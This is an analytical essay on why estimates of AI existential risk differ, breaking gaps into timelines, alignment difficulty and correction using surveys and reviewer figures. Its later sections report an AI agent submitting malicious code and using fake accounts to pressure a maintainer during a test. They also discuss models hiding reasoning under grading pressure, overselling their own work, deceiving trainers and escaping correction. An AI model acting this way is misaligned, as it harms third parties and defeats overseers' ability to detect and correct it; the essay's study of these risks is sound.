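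Some survey results look like probabilities but measure something else. LEAP's members forecast what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. An early version of the Forecasting Research Institute's report presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but the institute later corrected the wording, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share of the panel choosing a scenario can differ greatly from the probability of that scenario. If every member were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", none would expect a majority to choose it.

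Open-ended questions measure what people think of first. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey whose team read and categorised thousands of written answers from AI researchers. Extinction was not the respondents' main worry, and many of their concerns were more immediate and social. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, since a researcher can give a disaster a 5% chance and still write about something that is already happening.

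### A checklist for comparing two figures

1. **Outcome.** Write down exactly what each figure counts, including whether people can survive it. If one outcome is a special case of the other, ask both people how likely the narrower one is given the broader one.
2. **Cause.** Check whether each figure includes deliberate misuse, accidents, and wars or pandemics in which AI plays only a part.
3. **Assumptions.** If one figure assumes that AI arrives, multiply it by that person's own probability of arrival. Do the same for assumptions about regulation or the speed of progress, adding the risk in the cases where the assumption is false.
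4. **Deadline.** Find out whether the catastrophe has to begin or finish by the date given. Ask for a second forecast with the other person's deadline instead of assuming a constant rate.
5. **Type of number.** Check whether it is one person's credence, a group's mean or median, or a forecast of what other people will say.
6. **Form of the question.** Ask both people in the same format, then again in another, such as odds after percentages. If one person's answers differ by a factor of ten, a threefold gap between two people means little.
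7. **Missing numbers.** If a conversion needs a probability that nobody has given, use a range. A person's figure for a narrower outcome or an earlier deadline is a minimum for the broader or later one.

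## How much disagreement about AI timelines explains

Two people estimating the risk of the same outcome by the same deadline may expect AI at very different times. The arrival date affects their estimates because it determines whether dangerous AI exists before the deadline and how long people have to prepare. The first effect shows up in the timelines premise, while the second shows up in later premises, where it can look like a disagreement about alignment difficulty or correction.

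### Arriving before the deadline

The first effect shrinks as arrival becomes nearly certain, because no probability can exceed 100%. If one person gives arrival a 90% chance and another gives it 99%, that difference changes their totals by a factor of only 1.1. If their totals differ a hundredfold, timelines account for 2% of the gap on a log scale. For this effect alone to produce a hundredfold gap, one of them would have to give arrival a chance of 1% or less.

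The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament shows the fading. Some participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by a given year that AGI existed, and Hadshar reports their median estimates.

| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 2.2 |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.2 |

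Only five domain experts answered. A wider group of 12 to 15 experts gave almost the same medians for 2050 and 2100, but only 3% for 2030. Different timelines could therefore create a large gap between forecasts of catastrophe by 2030, but could add very little in this way to a gap between forecasts for 2100. Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 falls in between, and timelines accounted for 1% to 20% of the variance in his and his reviewers' estimates, depending on whose were included.

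### Having less time to prepare

To separate out the second effect, divide the future into periods. If fᵢ is the chance that dangerous AI arrives in period i, and rᵢ is the chance of catastrophe if it arrives then, the total is

P = f₁ × r₁ + f₂ × r₂ + … + fₙ × rₙ

Here are two hypothetical people who are both certain that such AI will arrive this century.

| AI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if so (both agree) | Dana's chance of arrival | Omar's chance of arrival |
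|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 30% | 80% | 5% |
| 2040 to 2070 | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 2070 to 2100 | 3% | 5% | 80% |
| Total risk | | 25.7% | 5.4% |

Dana's total is nearly five times Omar's, though they disagree only about the arrival date. But on a list of premises like Carlsmith's, with 2100 as the deadline, both would give 100% to the timelines premise. The whole gap would then look like disagreement about alignment difficulty and correction. They could avoid this mistake by asking each other for a separate risk estimate for each arrival period.

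This effect is limited because each total is a weighted average of the risks for the different periods. If two people agree on those risks, their totals can't differ by more than the ratio between the risks in the most and least dangerous periods, which is ten for Dana and Omar. A hundredfold gap would require AI to be at least a hundred times as dangerous if it came early as if it came late.

Estimates of the ratio tend to be far smaller. In Bates's second model, the risk was about twice as high if AGI arrived in 2024 as if it arrived in 2070. One concerned participant in the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration considered what it would mean if evaluators found dangerous abilities in AI by 2030. The participant wrote down a baseline of 35%, "plus 10% for shorter timelines", which is an increase by a factor of 1.3.

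The ratio was larger, at five to one, on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP. Its median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

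The fivefold ratio includes both effects of timelines. Suppose slow progress up to 2030 would cut the chance of dangerous AI arriving by 2100 from near certainty to 70%. That difference would account for a factor of 1.4, leaving 3.5 for everything else. Part of the remaining factor would come from AI being around for more years before 2100 if it arrives earlier, and the rest from people being less prepared.

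### Powerful AI and AI in charge

The two camps in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of 167 on the probability of existential catastrophe, but they agreed that "powerful AI" would probably arrive by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. Disagreement about whether it will arrive by 2100 therefore explains none of the gap. Its share is slightly negative, at −0.4%, because the sceptics thought arrival slightly more likely.

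Other milestones divided the camps much more.

| Milestone | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but people don't deploy it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force determining the future (median year) | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' highest forecast for economic growth (11.2%) was below the concerned group's lowest (15%). The groups' median forecasts for displacement were 405 years apart, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

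Rosenberg and colleagues investigated why sceptics expected such a long delay between powerful AI and displacement, partly by calling three of them. The sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks to keep needing people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also expected physical skills to lag behind cognitive ones, and thought AI would need robots to gain much power over the physical world. Some thought useful training data might run out. Others thought people might not deploy powerful AI widely, because of its cost or by choice.

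Concerned participants replied that AI could act in the physical world without robots, by working through computer systems or by bribing or blackmailing people. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that far more capable systems would soon follow. In their view, the date of powerful AI largely determines when later developments happen, whereas the sceptics treat the timing of those developments as a separate question.

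The displacement question is only partly about timelines. It asked participants when they would agree that AI's advantage in power over people was at least as great as people's advantage over other species was in 2023. The answer depends on how capable AI becomes and on whether people deploy it widely and keep control of it. Someone who expects correction to succeed will give a late date even if they expect very capable AI soon. Attributing the whole 405-year difference to timelines would therefore count much of the disagreement about correction as disagreement about timelines.

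The displacement question differs from the risk question, though. The concerned group's median of 2045 implies at least a 50% chance of displacement by 2100, but the group put existential catastrophe by then at 20%. In the discussion of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Ryan Greenblatt asked whether displacement includes people deferring to AI advisers who represent their interests, or gradually becoming AIs themselves. Josh Rosenberg agreed that the displacement question was "highly imperfect" and allowed for good outcomes.

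Greenblatt suggested asking instead when AI would be as far beyond people in capability as people are beyond field mice, setting aside any deliberate limits on AI's power. That would measure timelines better because the answer wouldn't depend on whether people keep control. Rosenberg said a question about superintelligence was among those the team most wished it had asked.

By a rough calculation, differing forecasts of displacement might explain between 28% and 42% of the log gap. If the sceptics' chance of displacement were the same every year, their median of 2450 would imply about a 12% chance by 2100, compared with somewhere between 50% and 100% for the concerned group. Most of the gap would come from what the groups expect after displacement, when the sceptics would see about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe and the concerned group 20% to 40%. The constant rate is a guess, however,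 and displacement would explain more if the sceptics think it is much less likely this century than in later ones.

Timing within the century could also matter, because AI that arrives in 2095 has only five years to cause a catastrophe by 2100. The survey had no question about when before 2100 powerful AI would arrive. The deadline may matter a great deal for one sceptic, who said their view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd to 24th centuries, because superintelligence would take a long time to arrive, more time to become misaligned, and then a long time to kill everyone.

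### Faster progress than forecasters expected

AI progress since 2022 provides a rough test of how much timelines matter. If timelines largely determine risk estimates, those estimates should have risen as forecasters came to expect advanced AI sooner.

Progress surprised both groups in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, lists the probabilities the groups had given to four outcomes that later happened.

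| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of two to four. If the results were independent, multiplying these factors would give a combined factor of about 65. But they share an obvious cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so the combined factor is much lower.

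This evidence concerns the speed of AI progress and does little to show who is right about the danger. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. A correlation for the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but four results would be too few to estimate it reliably.

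AI's ability to do long tasks nearly reached a LEAP forecast for the end of 2026 within weeks. METR measures this ability with a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

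The median superforecaster expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030. METR found in March 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the comparison is much weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the panel's "slow" scenario describes very capable AI. In a similar slow scenario from another of the institute's surveys, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. LEAP's 2% estimate for slow progress may therefore include some danger from quite capable AI. If so, the ratio between the risk under rapid progress and the risk under hardly any progress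 would be larger than LEAP's factor of five.

### Have risk estimates risen in step?

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five types of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years, though none seemed especially reliable.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026). The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it estimates that events are moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted.

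Between 2022 and 2026, superforecasters' probability of AGI rose much more for 2050 than for 2100. In 2026, LEAP's median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Together these imply at least a 40% chance by 2050, about twice the 20.5% that superforecasters gave in 2022. The probability for 2100 rose only from 74.8% to 80%, which would raise a risk estimate by a factor of 1.07 through the first effect. The two surveys had different members and different definitions of AGI, so both comparisons are approximate.

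AI researchers' median estimate of risk did not rise when their timelines shortened. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment stayed at 5%. Because many respondents give round numbers, the median could have stayed the same despite a modest rise in estimates, but probably not despite a sharp one.

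The Forecasting Research Institute's own surveys don't show a clear rise either. In its 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. In its 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave 15%, even on the assumption of rapid AI progress. Both surveys define a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. But the 2022 experts included specialists in nuclear war and pandemics, and about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, so the lower figure in 2026 may only reflect a different choice of experts.

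LEAP had the same 264 experts and superforecasters rate AI's likely impact by 2040 twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026, on a ten-point scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The scale doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so asking the same people twice about catastrophe would be a much better test.

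Timelines may matter even if risk estimates stay flat, because news about AI progress can arrive alongside reassuring news that offsets it. In 2023, for example, three concerned participants lowered their estimates because governments had started to take the risk seriously. Without that attention, shorter timelines might have raised estimates. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that moving the expected date by a decade or so would, by itself, close a hundredfold gap in risk estimates.

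In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive can hardly explain most of that pattern. A more general difference, such as how readily people expect the world to change suddenly, probably also explains some of the disagreement about AI.

### Expecting fast progress but slow effects

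Many people accept that AI will soon be very capable without expecting drastic consequences. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even assuming the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the economists expected annual US growth of only 3.5% by 2050. Without assuming a scenario, most forecast growth close to recent trends, citing slow adoption, possible infrastructure bottlenecks and the economic effects of earlier technologies.

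Karger and colleagues also found that most of the variance in the experts' long-run economic forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. They could separate these two sources directly because the experts gave a forecast for each scenario. The survey didn't cover catastrophe, and someone could expect modest growth right up to a disaster. Still, the result resembles that of the adversarial collaboration, where the camps agreed about powerful AI and disagreed about what would follow.

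People who think short timelines are very dangerous reply that slow adoption would not give people more time to solve alignment, because if AI takes over AI research, its abilities could increase long before most businesses adopt it. On this view, the danger depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. One concerned participant counted gradual progress among the sceptics' best arguments, because many AI systems of similar ability might then restrain one another. A person who expects AGI in 2030 and gradual improvement afterwards could therefore reasonably give a lower risk than someone who expects it in 2050 and a sudden jump.

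## How much disagreement about alignment difficulty explains

Timelines explain so little of the hundredfold gap that many people attribute it to alignment difficulty instead. In the discussion of Carlsmith's exchange with Soares, one reader suggested that the main reason risk estimates differ might be disagreement about the difficulty of inner alignment, which is getting an AI to end up with the goals its training was supposed to give it. Another reader strongly disagreed and thought that optimism about choosing the right training goals and about global coordination mattered much more.

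Both could be right about Carlsmith's version of the premise, because a person's answer to it depends partly on how they expect companies and governments to behave.

### What the premise covers

Someone can reject premise 3 without thinking that alignment is easy, because the premise compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. In Carlsmith's example, if the makers of house-cleaning robots can't get the robots' objectives right, we should expect the makers to struggle to sell robots, rather than expect to see lots of robots killing people's cats.

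The standard for "aligned" is also lower than it may sound, because the premise only concerns the situations a system actually meets. Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build a capable system that wouldn't seek unintended power in any physically possible situation, but he finds it much harder to judge how difficult the lower standard would be to meet. A system with imperfect goals could meet it if its abilities were narrow or people monitored it closely. He also thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would expose many problems unless the AI deceived its testers.

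Participants in a workshop on the Analytica model of Carlsmith's argument suggested splitting premise 3 into how likely people are to build misaligned APS systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also noted that the premise can be true while a careful developer succeeds in building aligned AI and a reckless competitor doesn't. Anyone estimating the later premises then has to consider both worlds where aligned AI helps with defence and worlds without aligned AI.

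*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, making it a separate claim that capable, misaligned systems will seek power. This is useful because some people expect a lot of misalignment but little power-seeking.

Neither split allows for degrees of difficulty. To include them, one can assign a probability to each level of difficulty, multiply it by the estimated chance that people end up using misaligned systems at that level, and add up the results. Here are two hypothetical people who agree about the technical problem.

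| How hard alignment is | Chance of this level (both agree) | Mia: misaligned systems in use, if so | Leo: misaligned systems in use, if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training is enough | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| It takes years of careful work | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| Nobody can solve it in time | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Total | | 28% | 74% |

Leo's total is 2.6 times Mia's, entirely because he expects developers to be less careful. If each had given only one number for alignment difficulty, they would have seemed to disagree about engineering.

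### Why Garfinkel gave 15%

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel called the alignment section the least convincing part of Carlsmith's report. He mainly criticized instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost anything. He accepted one version, that for the vast majority of possible goals the best plan involves harmful ways of gaining power. But he doubted that one could infer much from this about the systems people would actually train.

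He illustrated this with a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Nearly every possible goal about where the car should go requires the engine to be on. But if people consistently give negative feedback when the car starts its engine, the car will soon learn to leave it off. Giving the car many more possible speeds would greatly increase the number of goals that need the engine, but it wouldn't make this training any harder.

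Garfinkel also described an AI trained to avoid violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building has only one such door, so the AI learns to avoid only that door and later walks through fire exits elsewhere. It remains non-violent because it received so much feedback against violence. This AI is misaligned, but it doesn't seek power.

He thought training was unlikely to accidentally turn a helpful assistant into an AI able to conquer the world, because the two are so far apart. For that to happen, people would have to keep rewarding clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation along the way. Carlsmith replied that he was more worried about people rewarding good behaviour that comes from bad motives. An AI that can plan might behave well throughout training because it expects to gain power later.

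Garfinkel agreed that planning might make AI substantially riskier, since people might not notice an AI working out harmful plans internally. Carlsmith called the deception story "pretty specific" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen. He also counted the chance of training away power-seeking among his main sources of optimism. They largely recognised the same considerations but weighed them differently, so evidence about deceptive good behaviour should matter to both.

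In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad, who gave the premise 0.1%, raises five challenges to mathematical results that supporters use to argue that agents with many different goals would seek power. One of the paper's two main targets is a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Weakening these results removes a reason for a high estimate, but it doesn't by itself justify one as low as 0.1%, because training could produce power-seeking AI even if no theorem predicts it.

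### Why Soares gave 95%

Soares was answering Carlsmith's three-premise version, which doesn't first assume strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith lowered his own figure for the alignment-difficulty premise from 40% to 35% in that version, because without strong incentives fewer misaligned systems would look worth using. He gave strong incentives 80%, so the two figures imply that he would give the premise 15% if incentives were weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). The choice of version hardly matters for Soares, because even if he also gave strong incentives only 80%, he would have to give the premise at least 94% when incentives are strong to reach his overall 95%.

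Soares thought the premise requires only that alignment be too hard to finish between the time one team builds a sufficiently capable AI and the time somebody deploys one, not that it be extraordinarily difficult. He compared hoping alignment will be easy to hoping one's code won't have bugs. He also suspected that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith came from the words "superficially attractive to deploy". Soares expected developers to feel cornered by competition and talk themselves into using systems that didn't look very safe.

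Carlsmith expected years of useful practice on weaker systems before that point, and a much stronger reaction if a company's leaders saw their AI planning to kill people. When Soares asked where they differed, Carlsmith's best guess was that he was a little more optimistic about many things, including how competent society is and how suddenly AI improves. Much of the gap between 35% and 95% therefore comes from different expectations about how people will act and how fast AI will progress.

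Both Soares and Garfinkel used human evolution as evidence. Soares pointed out that natural selection favoured people who had children, yet people invented condoms. Training an AI to do well by some standard might likewise produce an AI that cares about something else. Garfinkel pointed out that evolution often rewarded violence, whereas people training an AI would almost never reward it. These arguments are compatible, and together they suggest that an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones, but not necessarily by being more violent.

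A more recent case for high risk also depends mostly on how people behave. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) gives an 80% chance of human extinction if people build superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Dickens objects that investment in AI capabilities is more than 100 times investment in safety, and that companies plan to have AI solve alignment for them. Cryptographers, by comparison, spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it.

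Dickens can imagine a risk below 25% if companies were still racing but took the problem seriously and invested accordingly. That change wouldn't make the technical problem of alignment easier. Someone who thinks companies are already careful enough could therefore agree with Dickens about the technical problem and still give a much lower estimate.

### The argument over Yudkowsky and Soares's book

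*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that strong enough training produces AI that pursues its own goals, that those goals will differ from what its makers wanted, and that even a small difference is fatal once the AI is powerful enough. On this view, people get only one attempt, because the first serious failure leaves nobody to learn from it.

The three founders of Mechanize, an AI company, replied that they expected safety work to succeed. One of their objections was that pessimists reach the same conclusion by many different arguments, which they took as a sign of motivated reasoning. This objection is weak because optimists also disagree. Some think alignment is easy, while others think it is hard but that people can control misaligned AI.

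Their better objection was that a theory with no testable predictions about systems before superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". Pessimists can dismiss good behaviour by current models by saying that superintelligence will be very different or that the models are only pretending, and either could be true. But a test can't be evidence in only one direction, so anyone who wouldn't find good behaviour at all reassuring shouldn't find bad behaviour alarming.

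Optimists can also be tempted to make their view hard to test, by attributing every failure to a lack of ability. For example, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that current models are already misaligned, partly because they oversell their own work. One reply is that they do this mostly because they are bad at judging what they have done, and that the problem will go away as they get better at it.

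A fairer test is to ask a model separately whether an action would be wrong. If it answers correctly but takes the action anyway, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the action.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In ten runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such cases in 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of these, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts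 to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

An optimist who shares Garfinkel's view would have expected this to be rare, because training should have taught the model to reject manipulation whatever its goal. A pessimist would have expected a capable agent to use whatever means helped with its task. The result, nine runs out of 43, fits the pessimist's expectation better. But the attack was also the kind of visible, limited failure that optimists expect to come first, and AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

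*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the challenge in a simulation to examine the obvious defence of Mythos 5, that it thought the people were part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets weren't real, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate.

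This incident is the fairer test described above, and the model failed it. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. The incident should raise very low estimates of misalignment in current systems. It is weaker evidence about long-term power-seeking, because the model was trying to complete an assigned task and didn't need a lasting aim of its own to act as it did.

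Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Optimists would have predicted improvement from training and pessimists improvement from test awareness, so this result shouldn't narrow their disagreement until someone separates the two explanations.

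Some evidence suggests that such serious incidents are uncommon. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found four earlier cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems and no others as severe. But because the scan began by looking for signs of internet access, it can't show how often models without internet access would have done the same if they had been connected.

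### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low". By summer 2026, Anthropic rated catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with several separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims concern safeguards.

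Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

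Optimists and pessimists about alignment would both have predicted a low risk from models that aren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so the review's overall verdict shouldn't change either side's view of how hard alignment is. The reasons for the verdict are more informative. Optimists might have expected that by 2026 a leading company could show outsiders that its training works, and pessimists would have doubted it. The review supports the pessimists' view on that point and counts somewhat against Carlsmith's expectation that ordinary testing will expose many problems, but it doesn't show that the models were misaligned.

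### Grading what a model writes in its reasoning

One way to look for misalignment is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the company disclosed that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", meaning that training scores could depend on what the models wrote in that reasoning.

Someone who took the toy car as a guide would predict that penalising the signs of bad behaviour stops the behaviour, while a pessimist would predict that it teaches a model to hide the signs. An important difference between the toy car and a model is that people can always see whether the car's engine is on.

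The disclosure doesn't show which of these happened, so by itself it shouldn't narrow the gap between the two camps. But it gives both a reason to be less reassured by reasoning that looks harmless.

### Why bad news narrows the gap and good news widens it

Suppose Garfinkel, Carlsmith and Soares all agreed that some evidence was twice as likely if the alignment premise is true as if it is false. That evidence would double each person's odds on the premise, and equally strong evidence against the premise would halve them.

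| | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Garfinkel's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figure | 15% | 40% | 95% | 6.3 |
| After bad news | 26% | 57% | 97% | 3.7 |
| After good news | 8% | 25% | 90% | 11 |

Bad news brings the three figures closer together because Soares's has almost no room to rise. Good news lowers all three figures but increases the ratios between them. Most of the 2026 evidence was bad news about current methods, so it should narrow the gap on this premise somewhat, almost entirely because optimists raise their figures. The gap would narrow less if they thought the evidence had little bearing on future systems.

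### When alignment difficulty comes first

Alignment difficulty is the largest source of the gap between Carlsmith and Garfinkel. It is also the largest source of disagreement across the reviewers as a group, because of Thorstad's 0.1% estimate. It is the second-largest source of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, and it explains none of the gap between Carlsmith and either Aschenbrenner or the typical superforecaster.

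Even for Carlsmith and Garfinkel, the ranking depends on how the premises are divided. Alignment difficulty (premise 3) accounts for 39% of the gap between their estimates, and timelines account for 30%. Splitting premise 3 into two parts that contributed equally would leave each with 19% and make timelines the largest single source, even though neither person's views had changed.

The definition of misalignment matters even more. Garfinkel noted that he was assuming some minimum level of seriousness when he gave premise 3 a 15% probability. If he had also counted milder cases, and put a further 40% chance on misalignment that would never do a trillion dollars of damage, his figure would have been 55%. His figure for premise 4, that misaligned systems do that much damage, would then have to fall from 50% to about 14%, because the added cases would not do that much damage. His total would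 still be 0.4%, but alignment difficulty's share of the gap would fall from 39% to −13%, and premise 4's share would rise from 10% to 61%.

The superforecasters' medians look a little like this, with 58% on alignment difficulty and only 25% on a trillion dollars of damage. Some of them may have defined misalignment more broadly than Garfinkel did, counting mild cases, which would explain part of their apparent pessimism about alignment. The broader definition couldn't explain their 5% for humanity permanently losing power, though, because that estimate is conditional on misaligned systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage.

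## How much disagreement about correction in time explains

The superforecasters' median probability for the premise that humanity permanently loses power was 5%. Kokotajlo, one of the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave it 95%. Multiplying the probabilities in each set of premises gives totals that differ by a factor of about 200. On a log scale, 55% of that gap comes from the loss-of-power premise and 24% from the premise before it, that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage. Alignment difficulty accounts for 5% of the gap, and timelines slightly narrow it.

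Correction can explain this much of the disagreement because people's estimates of it vary so widely. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, estimates for permanent disempowerment run from below 1% to 95%, while those for timelines run from 10% to above 99%, about a tenfold range.

### What stopping misaligned AI depends on

Correction can be as simple as a laboratory shutting down an AI that tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. Removing an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be far harder. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, where people can see and stop them. These early failures are called warning shots.

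He gives several reasons not to rely on them. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix may only hide it. For example, penalising an AI for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody would detect. More capable systems will also produce fewer warnings whether or not they are aligned, because they can better predict which attempts would fail. Some developers may carry on even after a clear warning because they think the risk is small or the profit justifies it.

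If AI improves quickly, people also have less time to learn from each failure, and a lead of a few months becomes a bigger advantage. Aschenbrenner thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems jointly deceived people for a long time. He expected defenders to have better cybersecurity, control over computing power, and help from other AI. Kokotajlo responded to this kind of optimism by arguing that it mostly depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways not to get useful ones.

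The AI also has to win, and a system that outperforms the best individual people may still lose to large organisations with the best available technology, including AI that works as intended. The system might need money, computers, factories or human helpers, and getting these could expose it.

Some of these considerations affect premise 4 instead of premise 5. One anonymous reviewer gave a trillion dollars of damage only 10%, expecting warning shots and the reaction to them to prevent anything so serious. The same reviewer gave permanent disempowerment 90%, which on its own looks like extreme pessimism about correction. Multiplying the two estimates gives 9%, compared with Carlsmith's 26%, so the reviewer was more optimistic than Carlsmith across the two premises.

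### Experts and other respondents in the 2022 survey

The survey behind the simulation in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* also compared self-described experts with all respondents. The last column breaks down the log gap between the two.

| Premise, given the ones above it | All 42 respondents | 14 experts | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | −5% |
| Aligned AI is at first much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% | 8% |
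| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 23% |
| The AI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 2% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% | 75.9% | 62% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 10% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% | 100% |

Bates wrote that the fifth premise appears to drive almost all of the difference between the groups. It accounts for 62%, and most of the rest comes from the premise about deliberate misuse. Experts thought misuse less likely (31%, against 37.5% for all respondents), which leaves more futures in which AI could get out of control by itself. That would raise their total even if they thought uncontrolled AI no more dangerous than other respondents did. Excluding the misuse premise, the fifth premise accounts for 81% of the remaining difference, which is closer to Bates's description.

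"All respondents" includes the experts, so the table understates the gap between experts and non-experts. The averages are geometric means of odds, so the averages for the other 28 people can be roughly estimated, assuming everyone answered every question. Their average for permanent disempowerment would be about 46%, and their product about 14%. The ratio between the two groups' products rises from 1.6 to 2.2, but the shares barely change, at 64% for permanent disempowerment and 21% for misuse.

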